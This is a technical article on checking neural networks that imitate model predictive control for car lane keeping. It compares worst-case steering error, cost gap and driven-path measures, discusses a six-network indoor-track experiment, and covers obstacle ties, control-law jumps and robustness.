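# Checking learned driving policies against model predictive control

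## Model predictive control, its learned copies, and what a check asks

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by planning repeatedly. At each time step, the controller measures the machine's state, uses a mathematical model to find the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, applies the first command, discards the rest and plans again. Refineries and chemical plants were early users of MPC, and engineers now also use it for robots, power electronics and cars. The planning takes computing time, however, and a car's processor has little to spare. Researchers therefore train neural networks to reproduce the controller's commands and run the networks instead. Anyone checking such a network can still run the original controller to get its command in any state, an advantage that is rare in machine learning.

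### Keeping a car in its lane

*Lane Keeping Assist System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, describes a controller that keeps a 1,575-kilogram car in its lane at 15 metres per second. A camera measures the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. The controller turns the front wheels to bring both close to zero. It computes a new steering angle every tenth of a second, plans ten steps ahead (one second, or 15 metres of road), and can turn the wheels at most half a radian, about 29 degrees, to either side.

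The state is the list of numbers that describe the car at one instant. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses four: the lateral offset, the heading error, and the rates at which these two change. The rates matter because a car 20 centimetres left of centre and drifting back needs different steering from one drifting further out. The vehicle in the paper is a small real one that drives on an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. It receives a command every 20 milliseconds, so if each prediction step is also 20 milliseconds, its ten-step plan covers three centimetres.

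Both set-ups predict the car's motion with the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. Each tyre produces a sideways force proportional to its slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels. The two forces together accelerate the car sideways. One acts ahead of the centre of gravity and the other behind it, so an imbalance between them turns the car. The proportionality holds only for small slip angles, so the model does not cover skidding. Road curvature is a known input. On a bend, the correct heading rotates at a rate equal to speed times curvature, and a controller given the curvature in advance can start steering before any error appears. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot, 2021) uses a simpler model with the same name, which has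 no tyre forces and assumes the car moves exactly where it points.

Written once in general form, with $x$ for the state and $u$ for the command, the optimisation is

$$V_N(x)=\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_j,u_j)+V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j),\qquad x_j\in\mathcal X,\qquad u_j\in\mathcal U,\qquad x_N\in\mathcal X_f .$$

Here $f$ is the model and $N$ the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The stage cost $\ell$ puts a price on each step and the terminal cost $V_f$ on the state in which the plan ends. The sets $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and commands, and $\mathcal X_f$, the terminal set, contains the permitted end points. If $u_0^*(x)$ is the first command of the best plan, the control law is simply

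$$\kappa(x)=u_0^*(x).$$

For lane keeping, the stage cost is usually a weighted sum of squares. Fink (2021) explains in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* that a heavier weight on the state reduces the errors faster, while a heavier weight on the command keeps the steering gentler. Vu and colleagues also penalise changes in steering from one step to the next. Their limits on steering angle and steering rate are hard, but their limits on the state are soft, so the optimiser can break them if it accepts a penalty. This matters for safety because an optimal plan can cross a soft limit on lateral offset.

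The control law $\kappa$ is a fixed function of the state, and running a solver is only one way to evaluate it. In an example small enough to solve by hand, the state is a single offset $x$ in metres, and each command shifts the car sideways by $u$ metres, with a limit of 0.3 metres per step in either direction. The horizon is two steps, and the cost is the sum of the squared offsets and squared shifts. The best first command is then $-0.6x$ for offsets up to half a metre, and 0.3 metres towards the centre for larger offsets, so $\kappa$ consists of three straight pieces.

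The same toy example shows the difference between open-loop and closed-loop operation. From an offset of 0.5 metres, the best plan is to shift by 0.3 and then by 0.1. Open-loop operation would execute both shifts without measuring the offset again. The controller instead applies the first shift, measures an offset of 0.2, solves again and commands 0.12, because the horizon now extends one step further. In this closed loop, each command changes the next state the controller receives. The path driven therefore differs from every plan, even when the model is perfect.

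### Where a plan has to end

A state is feasible if at least one sequence of commands starting from it satisfies all the constraints. With a short horizon, a plan can satisfy every constraint for one second and still leave the car in an infeasible state. The solver then returns no plan while the car is still moving.

The standard remedy, which Fink sets out for linear models, is to choose a terminal set that is control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted command leads to another state in the set. (An invariant set, without the qualifier, is one that the controlled system never leaves once inside.) In lane keeping, such a set could consist of the small offsets and heading errors that a simple proportional steering law can keep within limits indefinitely.

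Suppose the solver has found a plan, the controller applies its first command, and the car arrives exactly where the model predicted. The remaining commands are still permitted and still end in the terminal set. Because that set is invariant, one more permitted command can be appended that keeps the car inside it. A feasible plan therefore exists at the next step and, by repetition, at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Fink uses the same shifted plan to prove stability. With a suitable terminal cost, the shifted plan's cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost just incurred, so the optimal cost keeps falling until the car settles on the centreline. A quantity that falls in this way, like the energy of a damped pendulum, is a Lyapunov function. Fink prefers a large terminal set because a small one reduces the set of starting states from which the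 plan can reach it in time.

Both arguments hold only if the car arrives where the plan predicted. A network that commands a slightly different steering angle violates that condition at the first step.

### Replacing the solver with a network

As MPC moved from process plants to robots and power electronics, the time available for each solution fell from hours to milliseconds or microseconds, and the controller often had to run on an embedded processor with little memory. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that the exact controller consistently overran the tool's one-millisecond control cycle, while a network trained to approximate it ran in real time.

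Since $\kappa$ is a fixed function, one could also compute all its pieces beforehand and store them. Explicit MPC does this for linear models with quadratic costs, where the law is piecewise linear, like the toy's. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, point out that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, which itself grows with the horizon. Ten steps with upper and lower limits on steering, steering rate and offset give sixty inequalities, and so $2^{60}$ combinations of limits that a plan might touch. Most never occur, but the rest may still need more memory than an embedded computer has. A network has a fixed size and takes the same amount of computation in every state.

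The gain in speed depends on the problem. On a simulated car with a nonlinear model, Costa Vianna and colleagues found that the network took microseconds and the solver milliseconds. MathWorks' *Imitate MPC Controller for Lane Keeping Assist*, which has a small linear problem, notes that its network is no more computationally efficient than the solver. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sensible condition for straightforward copying: the MPC already performs well enough in closed loop, and only its computing time is a problem. Costa Vianna and colleagues had another reason to keep their networks small: formal verification becomes harder as a network grows.

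To train the network by supervised learning, one collects many states, solves the optimisation in each, records the first command, and adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the recorded commands, usually in mean squared error. In the MathWorks imitation example, the states are drawn at random. The network has six inputs (lateral velocity, yaw rate, lateral deviation, relative yaw angle, previous steering angle and the turning rate of the road) and three hidden layers of 45 units. Its root-mean-square error on held-out examples is 0.0247 radians, about 1.4 degrees. The last layer limits the steering angle to 60 degrees either side, whatever the network's weights are. It cannot limit the lateral offset in the same way, because the offset depends on what the car does next.

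Other groups draw their examples from driving. Vu and colleagues began with recordings of the MPC driving on the track, so most of their data came from situations that a competent controller reaches. Costa Vianna and colleagues trained on artificial paths and tested on a simulated race track. A network trained only on straight paths strayed up to 4.6 centimetres from the MPC's trajectory. Adding sinusoidal and spiral paths, while keeping the number of examples constant, reduced the maximum deviation to 0.39 centimetres.

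### Candidate and baseline

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the checking task in a form that suits all of these cases. There is a baseline policy, expensive to evaluate but known to be stable, and a candidate policy that is cheap to evaluate and comes with no guarantee. In driving, the baseline is the reference controller $\kappa$ and the candidate is the learned policy, written $\pi$ here. One chooses a region of states $\mathbb X$ and a function $g$ of the two commands that is non-negative whenever the property of interest holds. Verification means proving that

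$$0\le\min_{x\in\mathbb X}\,g\big(\kappa(x),\pi(x)\big).$$

The simplest choice of $g$ is an allowed difference minus the actual one. The quantity to compute is then the worst-case error,

$$\gamma=\max_{x\in\mathbb X}\,\lVert\kappa(x)-\pi(x)\rVert_\infty ,$$

where the norm picks out the largest discrepancy among the components of the command. For steering alone it is the absolute difference between two angles. Schwan and colleagues applied the framework to a DC-DC power converter, not to a car, but nothing in the definition depends on that.

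This is a much stronger requirement than a good test score. The 1.4 degrees in the MathWorks example is an average over randomly chosen states, so the error could still be 20 degrees in a part of the region that the sample barely covered. The maximum $\gamma$ covers every state in the region, sampled or not. But it only measures the difference between two controllers, so a perfect copy of a badly designed MPC would pass with $\gamma=0$. The value of the comparison therefore depends on three further questions, which need different kinds of evidence.

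Whether the copy matches the reference is a question about two functions, so one can study it without moving a car. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, however, the two functions have different inputs. The optimiser uses ten samples of the curvature ahead and the rates of both errors, whereas the network receives four curvature samples and no rates. Two situations can therefore give the network identical inputs even though the optimiser steers differently in each, and no amount of training can then remove the network's error in both situations.

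In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) warn that a small approximation error does not in general guarantee stability or respect for the constraints. An optimal plan may run right along a limit, where the slightest error in the wrong direction crosses it. Their own example is a pair of coupled water tanks, but Vu and colleagues make a similar point about cars, that a small steering error may have much larger consequences near tight curves or active constraints than elsewhere. In the toy problem, a copy that always errs by three centimetres to one side does little harm. The car settles five centimetres off centre, because the control law removes 60 per cent of any moderate offset at each step. Turning a bound on $\gamma$ into a guarantee requires a baseline with room for error, such as robust MPC, which keeps its constraints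 despite disturbances up to a stated size.

*Do both hold in the situations the car will meet?* Every result about $\gamma$ concerns a chosen region $\mathbb X$, and the car may leave it. MathWorks compares the two controllers in closed loop and finds that their trajectories align closely, but only in a single simulated run of 30 steps, from a random start within one metre of the lane centre, with no bend tighter than a 100-metre radius. The network also has no separate input for speed, because the MPC it copies uses a model with one fixed speed. Vu and colleagues describe how the learned policy can itself create unfamiliar situations, as each steering mismatch shifts the next state a little until the car reaches states that are rare or absent in the training data. The MPC's own model also fails in some situations, such as an icy bend where tyre forces no longer follow the bicycle model.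 There, the two controllers may agree exactly and both steer wrongly.

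## Measures of agreement: steering error, added cost and driven path

The worst-case error $\gamma$ compares the two controllers by subtracting one command from the other. One can also compute how much more the best available plan costs after the car carries out the learned policy's command, or let each controller drive and compare the paths. These measures can rank the same policies differently, as they did when Vu and colleagues tested six networks on their small vehicle.

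### Steering error

The approximation error in a state $x$ is

$$e(x)=\pi(x)-\kappa(x),$$

which for lane keeping is the steering error. It is cheap to compute: one solves the optimisation, evaluates the network and subtracts. The result covers a single state, however, and any summary depends on which states one includes and how one combines them. An early example comes from *Performance Analysis of Deep Neural Network Controller for Autonomous Driving* (2021), in which a network copied a nonlinear MPC on a simulated 1:43-scale car. On the training route, the two steering angles differed by 0.28 degrees on average. On corners with unfamiliar curvature, the average was 0.63 degrees and the largest difference 3.22 degrees.

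Both controllers also have to receive the same state. If each drives its own car, the cars drift apart, and after a few steps the two commands respond to different situations. Tătulea-Codrean, Mariani and Engell (2020), in *Design and Simulation of a Machine-learning and Model Predictive Control Approach*, met this problem with a simulated one-tenth-scale race car. The network's commands differed from the MPC's by about 3.75 per cent on the training track and 7.3 per cent on a scaled-down Nürburgring, but they warn against comparing the outputs directly because the network took a slightly different line. Letting the network drive and running the solver on every state it reaches gives a cleaner comparison.

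A steering error in degrees also leaves out the consequences, which depend heavily on speed. If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase steers one degree wrong for a tenth of a second at 15 metres per second, it turns by about half a degree, ignoring tyre slip. If nothing corrects this, the car moves 14 centimetres sideways during the next second. At 1.5 metres per second, the same steering error moves it 1.4 millimetres sideways.

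### The cost gap

Since the reference controller minimises a cost, that cost can also put a price on a wrong command. Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, used this idea to train networks, and Vu and colleagues applied it to steering. To compute the price in a state $x$, one fixes the opening command of the plan at the learned policy's value, $u=\pi(x)$, and optimises the remaining commands as usual, with the same model and constraints:

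$$Q(x,u)=\min_{u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}}\Big[\ell(x,u)+\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\ell(x_j,u_j)+V_f(x_N)\Big],\qquad x_1=f(x,u).$$

Subtracting the cost of the unrestricted optimum gives the cost gap,

$$\Delta(x)=Q\big(x,\pi(x)\big)-V_N(x).$$

In the toy problem, the best plan from an offset of 0.5 metres (shifts of 0.3 and 0.1) has a total cost of 0.400. If a copy first shifts by only 0.2, the best second shift is 0.15 and the total cost is 0.425, so the cost gap is 0.025.

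The gap is never negative, because forcing the first command only removes plans the MPC could have chosen, and the minimum over fewer plans cannot be lower. The gap is zero when the two commands agree. If the best first command is unique, any other command makes the gap positive.

For small errors the gap takes a simple form. Suppose that the MPC's command lies strictly inside its limits and that $Q$ is smooth there. Because $\kappa(x)$ minimises $Q$, the slope of $Q$ with respect to the command is zero at that point. The linear term of the Taylor expansion therefore vanishes, which leaves

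$$\Delta(x)\approx\tfrac12\,e(x)^{\top}H\,e(x),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $Q$ with respect to the command, in other words the curvature of the cost. With steering as the only command, $H$ is a single number, and the gap is half the squared steering error times that number. In the toy problem $\tfrac12H$ is 2.5, so an error of 0.1 costs $2.5\times0.01=0.025$, as before.

For a linear model with quadratic costs and no active limits, Vu and colleagues derive

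$$\tfrac12H=R+S+B^{\top}P_1B .$$

Here $R$ is the weight on steering and $S$ the weight on changes in steering. The matrix $B$ describes how a steering command changes the next state, and $P_1$ determines the lowest cost attainable from that state. Only the last term concerns where the car goes. None of these quantities depends on the car's current position or on the bend ahead. So as long as no limit is active, the cost gap for steering is the squared steering error multiplied by a constant, and it is the same for a harmless error as for a dangerous one of the same size.

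The same error can add more cost when a limit is active. From an offset of one metre, the best shift in the toy problem would be 0.6 without limits, so the MPC applies the permitted maximum of 0.3. A copy that shifts by 0.2 now has a cost gap of 0.19, more than seven times the earlier figure for the same error. The slope of $Q$ need not be zero at a limit, so the gap can include a linear term. Here, falling short by $e$ gives a gap of $1.6e+3e^2$. This is one reason a small error can matter more in a tight bend, where the steering may already be at its limit.

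Ghezzi and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained some networks on the squared command error and others on $Q$. From starting positions of medium difficulty, the average cost of a run was almost the same (2.27 and 2.31, against 1.89 for the MPC), but the networks trained on $Q$ violated a constraint in 9 per cent of runs, against 22.5 per cent for the others. Their commands were smoother but strayed further from the MPC's, so they would have looked worse if judged by command error. These figures exclude the worst 1 per cent of results, to keep runs in which a policy failed to stabilise the pole from dominating the averages, but a safety check needs to include those runs. Training on $Q$ is also slow, at about 4 batches per second against 152 for ordinary imitation, because each training example requires a new optimisation.

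The cost gap depends on the MPC's model, weights and horizon, so it excludes any harm that the model omits or that occurs after the end of the plan. It is undefined if the forced command breaks a hard limit, for instance when the network turns the wheels faster than the rate limit allows. It also measures the added cost of a single wrong command followed by optimal driving, whereas the learned policy stays in control and may err again 20 milliseconds later.

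### The driven path

Letting each controller drive the same road from the same start captures repeated errors. The path difference is the distance between the two resulting paths, whereas the tracking error is the distance between one car and the line it should follow. A learned policy that corrects a consistent error of the MPC has a large path difference but a small tracking error.

Neither the steering error nor the cost gap determines the path. In the toy problem, the copy with a constant three-centimetre error settled five centimetres off centre. If its errors alternate between left and right instead, the car ends up swinging 2.1 centimetres to either side of the centre. The size of the command error and the cost gap of 0.00225 are the same at every step of both drives, which differ only in the direction of the errors.

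Costa Vianna and colleagues trained their networks on the squared steering error but judged them mainly by the path difference, which they considered more representative of how well a controller follows a trajectory. Their best network, which had sigmoid units in its hidden layers, stayed within 0.17 centimetres of the MPC's path over two laps of their simulated race track at 3 metres per second, with a mean difference of 0.059 centimetres.

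De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, object that distance between trajectories is itself an indirect measure of control quality. Using it means assuming that the policy controls the system badly in states far from the expert's trajectory and well in states near it. It also doesn't distinguish an error that the next step corrects from one that leads to instability. They work with a rotating pendulum, but the objection also applies to driving, where a deviation of ten centimetres from the MPC's line is harmless in the middle of a wide lane but serious beside a barrier.

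When the controller also sets the speed, the driven paths can be compared either by the cars' positions at the same moment or by the lines they follow on the road. At 20 metres per second, a car that trails the other by a tenth of a second is two metres away by the first measure, even though it may be following exactly the same line.

### Six networks on an indoor track

The experiment by Vu and colleagues shows how these measures relate on a small real vehicle. A forward-facing camera finds the lane on an indoor track whose exact shape is known from a CAD drawing. For the evaluation, a separate system measures the vehicle's position using printed AprilTag markers. Another controller holds the speed at 0.15 metres per second, so the networks control only the steering, which is limited to 28 degrees either side. Each network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output. The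 inputs are the lateral offset, the heading error, four samples of road curvature, the speed and the previous steering angle.

The imitation policy was trained to minimise the squared steering error, the cost-gap policy to minimise $\Delta$, and the hybrid policy to minimise a combination of the two plus a term that rewards provable stability. Each policy also had a version retrained with additional states that the networks had reached while driving, labelled with the MPC's commands.

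| Controller | Mean steering error (degrees) | Mean cost gap | Lateral error (m, RMS) | Heading error (rad, RMS) | Steering change per step (degrees, RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | – | – | 0.0415 | 0.2618 | 6.41 |
| Imitation | 3.21 | 0.0216 | 0.0565 | 0.2607 | 0.608 |
| Imitation, retrained | 1.82 | 0.0097 | 0.0466 | 0.2713 | 1.06 |
| Cost gap | 2.78 | 0.0152 | 0.0558 | 0.2608 | 0.812 |
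| Cost gap, retrained | 2.61 | 0.0192 | 0.0394 | 0.2715 | 1.40 |
| Hybrid | above 1.82 | 0.0350 | 0.0430 | 0.2680 | 7.67 |
| Hybrid, retrained | above 1.82 | 0.0165 | 0.0388 | 0.2538 | 2.00 |

Of the six networks, the retrained imitation policy had the smallest steering error and the smallest cost gap, and its lateral error was 0.0466 metres. The retrained hybrid policy had a larger steering error and cost gap, but its lateral error was 0.0388 metres, below the MPC's own 0.0415. The retrained cost-gap policy also had a lower lateral error than the MPC. Across the six networks, the rankings by cost gap and by lateral error are almost unrelated (the rank correlation is −0.03). Retraining the cost-gap policy raised its cost gap by a quarter but reduced its lateral error by 29 per cent.

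A copy can track better than the original MPC because the MPC also penalises steering effort and plans with an imperfect model, so its commands do not minimise the measured lateral error. The MPC's steering also jumped by 6.4 degrees (root mean square) from one 20-millisecond step to the next, about ten times as much as the plain imitation policy's. Some of the steering error may therefore be jitter that a copy can drop without harm.

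The cost gap also seems to have provided little information beyond the steering error in this experiment. For the four policies trained on a single objective, the mean cost gap divided by the square of the mean steering error is between 0.0020 and 0.0029, roughly the constant ratio expected when no limit is active. The low speed is a likely reason. If the ten-step plan covers only three centimetres, the forced command covers three millimetres. With a 20-centimetre wheelbase, a three-degree steering error over that distance displaces the vehicle by about 0.02 millimetres by the end of the plan. Nearly all of the gap then comes from the steering weights $R$ and $S$, unless the terminal cost is very heavy. The cost gap might follow the lateral error much more closely on a faster car or with a longer horizon.

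The paper reports no repeated runs, error bars or track length. The retrained hybrid's advantage over the MPC is 2.7 millimetres, which could easily be due to chance in a single drive. Its advantage over the retrained imitation policy is 7.8 millimetres, which is somewhat more reliable, but the paper doesn't estimate how much results vary from lap to lap. The most convincing pattern is that retraining reduced the lateral error of all three policies (imitation, cost-gap and hybrid).

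The steering errors come from the control logs of each policy's own drive, so the averages cover different states, and a policy that happened to stay in easy states would look more faithful. The heading error is between 14.5 and 15.6 degrees for every controller, including the MPC, so most of it probably comes from something they share, such as the track, the lane detection or the measurement. At 0.15 metres per second, the tyres hardly slip and a wrong command has little effect before the next one replaces it, so the experiment doesn't show how the three measures relate at road speeds.

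### What other driving studies compare

The older studies measured such different things that their results are hard to compare. *Performance Analysis of Deep Neural Network Controller for Autonomous Driving* compared steering errors in simulation, but for a real 1:43-scale car driving at one metre per second, it compared the highest and lowest commands in each of five track sections and plotted the paths. Similar extremes are weak evidence of agreement, because two controllers can reach the same highest and lowest steering angles in a bend but differ at every moment in between.

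Li, Ozbay and Jiang, in *Physics-informed Machine Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, did not measure command error, which makes sense because they trained their lane-change network directly on the MPC's cost function, without showing it the MPC's commands. In a simulated lane change with a speed increase from 75 to 80 km/h, the MPC averaged 79.98 km/h and the network 79.77 km/h. Their peak accelerations were 1.81 and 1.42 m/s², and their peak steering angles were 0.30 and 0.20 radians. The two steering angles must therefore have differed by at least 5.7 degrees when the MPC steered hardest. A test of steering error would have rejected the network, but Li and colleagues judge the trajectories roughly equivalent.

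In *Real-time Gaussian Process based Approximate Model Predictive Trajectory Tracking Control*, Rose, Theiner and Findeisen (2026) approximated an MPC with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that interpolates between stored examples. They drove a small real car around a track at 0.5 metres per second with each controller and averaged the stage cost incurred over a lap. This closed-loop cost includes steering effort and tracking error and, unlike the cost gap, counts the effect of every successive mistake. It was 0.0081 for the MPC and 0.0092 for the approximation, an increase of 14 per cent. Both controllers kept the car within two centimetres of the reference path.

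The approximation ran on the car's own Raspberry Pi and issued a new command every millisecond, whereas the MPC ran on an external computer and issued one every five milliseconds. The comparison is therefore imperfect, since faster updates may have compensated for some of the approximation error. The results are averages over a single lap, which cannot separate the effect of faster updates from that of approximation error.

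For larger vehicles, recent work remains mostly in simulation. In *ExAMPC*, Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025) trained models to predict the MPC's whole planned trajectory, for valet parking at up to 20 kilometres per hour and racing at up to 330. They tested on detailed vehicle simulations with 15 degrees of freedom. Predicting the full plan makes it possible to check whether the predicted motion stays within its constraints, and penalising violations during training reduced them by 93 per cent. However, comparing plans does not measure agreement between driven paths. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025) compares the driving of a learner with that of its demonstrator. The learner uses reinforcement learning, which can in principle improve on the demonstrator, so close agreement is not the aim.

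Studies of driving software that does not copy an MPC are consistent with the small-vehicle experiment. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) notes that error on held-out examples covers only states the expert reaches and does not by itself establish driving competence. In *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (2026), several methods followed the requested lateral acceleration more closely than the baseline did, but did not necessarily improve the path or the lap time.

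Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, added a layer that refines and executes a learned planner's trajectories without changing the planner itself. On 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89 and the number of collisions fell from 117 to 97. Because the planner did not change, its open-loop agreement with recorded trajectories stayed the same.

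*Behavior Cloning of MPC for 3-DOF Robotic Manipulators* (2026), however, reports that offline error aligned closely with closed-loop performance for networks that copied the MPC of a robot arm. The arm had to reach a target, and its mean final error was 2.9 centimetres. Even with relaxed tolerances, about 15 per cent of the attempts failed.

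## When the optimiser gives a single answer worth matching

All the measures of agreement treat the reference command $\kappa(x)$ as one definite number. For this to hold, a feasible plan must exist in state $x$, the solver must find the best one, and no other plan can be equally good. The command should also change gradually from one state to the next, because a network's output does. Both controllers also need the same information. If any of these conditions fails, the difference between the two controllers' commands may not be the network's error.

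Simple lane keeping meets most of these conditions. With a linear model, linear limits, quadratic costs and a penalty on steering, the cost has a single minimum, and the best command varies continuously with the state. The toy problem is one such case. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, uses the same problem, with a limit of 1 instead of 0.3, as an example of a well-behaved controller. Obstacles and nonlinear models can remove these properties.

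### Two equally good ways round an obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a narrow obstacle in the exact middle of a wide lane. Steering 5 degrees left takes it safely past, and steering 5 degrees right does so at the same cost. The solver's answer then depends on the initial guess from which it starts its search. If each answer appears in half of the training examples, a network that outputs $u$ has a mean squared error of

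$$\tfrac12(u-5)^2+\tfrac12(u+5)^2=u^2+25 ,$$

which is smallest at $u=0$. Training therefore produces a network that drives straight into the obstacle. If 70 per cent of the examples go left, the best output is 2 degrees left, which may not be enough either.

If the solver steers left, the collision course differs from its answer by 5 degrees and the safe command to the right differs by 10. A test with a tolerance of 6 degrees would accept the collision course and reject the safe manoeuvre.

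The cost gap avoids part of this problem because it is zero for both safe commands, each of which begins a plan with the lowest possible cost. However, the cost gap assumes optimal driving after the forced command, and going straight for one time step adds little cost while the obstacle is still far away. A network that never swerves could therefore have small gaps until shortly before it crashes.

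One could also measure the distance to the nearest good command. If $K(x)$ is the set of optimal first commands, this distance is

$$d(x)=\min_{u\in K(x)}|\pi(x)-u| .$$

The score is 0 for both safe commands and 5 for going straight. But it doesn't measure whether successive commands belong to the same plan. If $K(x)$ includes every local optimum, a policy could steer left and right on alternate steps, score 0 each time and still hit the obstacle.

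### Policies that keep several answers

In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems, averaging and alternating, with a seven-joint robot arm that can reach the same position in several ways. To collect examples, they started the solver from a random guess at the beginning of each run. An ordinary network trained on squared error then reached the target in 10.26 per cent of 8,750 simulated attempts, compared with 93.18 per cent for the MPC.

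Their alternative was a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in five steps, leaving a plan that resembles the training examples for that state. Different random numbers can lead to different plans, so the model doesn't have to average them. It succeeded in 95.76 per cent of attempts. It could beat the MPC because the solver occasionally failed to converge to a good solution, and the researchers had removed such solutions, about 5 per cent of the data, before training. In states where the solver failed, disagreement with it counted in the network's favour. When the MPC succeeded, it was still more precise, with a mean final position error of 0.54 millimetres, compared with 5.63 for the diffusion model.

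Drawing a new plan independently at every step made the commands switch between alternatives, and the resulting vibration was too strong for the real arm. Marquez Julbe and colleagues therefore pulled each new plan towards the previous one while removing the noise, and stopped adding fresh noise in the last denoising steps. In simulation, the two changes together cut the median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from 1,149 to 58 radians per second cubed, compared with 8 for the MPC.

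The random initial guesses make this a harsh test for the ordinary network. A solver that always started from the same guess would probably have given more consistent examples and narrowed the gap between the two networks. The diffusion model did not solve the obstacle problem completely. In simulations with a sphere of 20 centimetres radius in the arm's way, the MPC never let the arm enter the sphere by more than 2 millimetres. The diffusion model stayed within that tolerance in 88.5 per cent of runs and the ordinary network in 80.3 per cent. Drawing 100 plans and choosing one without a collision raised the diffusion model's figure to 95.1 per cent.

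A policy whose output depends on random numbers as well as on the state is also harder to verify, because a worst-case error would have to cover every command it might produce.

### Where the command jumps

If the car is slightly left or right of the middle of the lane, passing the obstacle on that side is optimal. The best command is now unique in every state except the exact middle, where it jumps by 10 degrees.

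Rawlings shows that a smooth cost with two local minima can make the best command jump. As the state changes, one minimum drops below the other and the best command switches to it abruptly, although the optimal cost changes continuously. Constraints can also cause a jump by ruling out a whole group of plans at once. In driving, this might happen when the gap between two parked cars becomes just too narrow.

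A standard network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jump. Suppose its output in the middle of the lane is $c$. Just to either side, the output is still close to $c$, while the MPC commands 5 degrees left on one side and 5 degrees right on the other. At least one of the errors is therefore 5 degrees or arbitrarily close to it. In general,

$$\gamma\ge\tfrac12 J ,$$

where $J$ is the size of the jump, however long one trains the network.

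The error also extends over some distance. If the network's output can change by at most 20 degrees per metre of lateral offset, it needs 40 centimetres to go from 4 degrees left to 4 degrees right, and the error exceeds one degree throughout that strip. A network whose output changes faster has a narrower strip, but random tests are more likely to miss it.

### Conditions for a gradual change

Alsmeier and colleagues use a known theorem to rule out jumps near a given state. The theorem applies to optimisation problems that depend on a parameter, here the car's state, and has three conditions on the solution and the limits it touches (the active constraints).

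- The active constraints are independent, so none of them merely repeats or combines the others.
- Every active constraint really holds the plan back, and relaxing it would lower the cost. This is strict complementarity.
- The cost curves upwards in every direction that the active constraints leave open. The plan then lies at the bottom of a bowl and not in a flat valley of equally good plans. This is the second-order sufficient condition.

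If all three hold, the solution moves smoothly as the state changes a little, and the same constraints stay active. The command then has a local Lipschitz constant $L$, so that

$$|\kappa(x_1)-\kappa(x_2)|\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for all states $x_1$ and $x_2$ in some neighbourhood of the original one. In the toy problem, $L$ is 0.6 for offsets below half a metre. At exactly half a metre, the best shift is 0.3 even without the limit, so the plan touches the limit but the limit doesn't hold it back. Strict complementarity fails there, but the control law only has a kink. The conditions are sufficient for continuity, not necessary.

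They also don't exclude ties. In the obstacle example, the plan to the left and the plan to the right can each satisfy all three, because each is a separate local minimum. For problems of this kind, Alsmeier and colleagues fix one solution branch, which means choosing among the solutions consistently as the state varies, without requiring the chosen one to be the global optimum. Always passing on the left would be one such rule. The reference is then continuous across the middle of the lane, and a network can copy it. However, a car that is already well to the right takes a worse route by the optimiser's objective, and from some positions passing on the left may be impossible, so the branch ends.

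The solver must also stay on the chosen branch. Starting each search from the previous solution, called a warm start, usually keeps it there during a drive, but this is less reliable when solving thousands of unrelated states to build a training set.

Alsmeier and colleagues point out that the states in which strict complementarity fails typically form surfaces with no volume, so a random state is unlikely to lie exactly on one. Their closed-loop guarantee assumes noise with a continuous distribution, which makes the probability of landing on such a surface zero. This deals well with kinks but helps less with jumps, because a continuous network is also wrong in the strip beside the surface. For the same reason, their method of using a nearby solved example to bound the error requires that the example lie in the same smooth neighbourhood, which a dense grid of examples doesn't ensure.

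### References that tiny errors destabilise

A jump in the reference can do more harm than a large value of $\gamma$. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004), Grimm, Tuna and colleagues presented controllers that are stable without disturbances but that arbitrarily small disturbances can destabilise. Their conference paper *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) gives two settings in which this can occur: state constraints, and terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. In *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, Teel describes the result as trajectories that stay a fixed distance from the point they should reach.

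The obstacle example shows how a disturbance could have such an effect. The car starts to pass on the left, a tiny error moves it back across the middle, the best plan changes to passing on the right, and the next error moves it back to the left. It never completes either manoeuvre. A copy's approximation error is a disturbance of this kind. If the reference has no robustness, no positive bound on $\gamma$ is small enough to make the copy safe.

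*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) reports that linear MPC with quadratic costs and linear constraints doesn't have this weakness. It also credits Grimm's group with showing that a nonlinear controller has some robustness if either its control law or its optimal cost is continuous.

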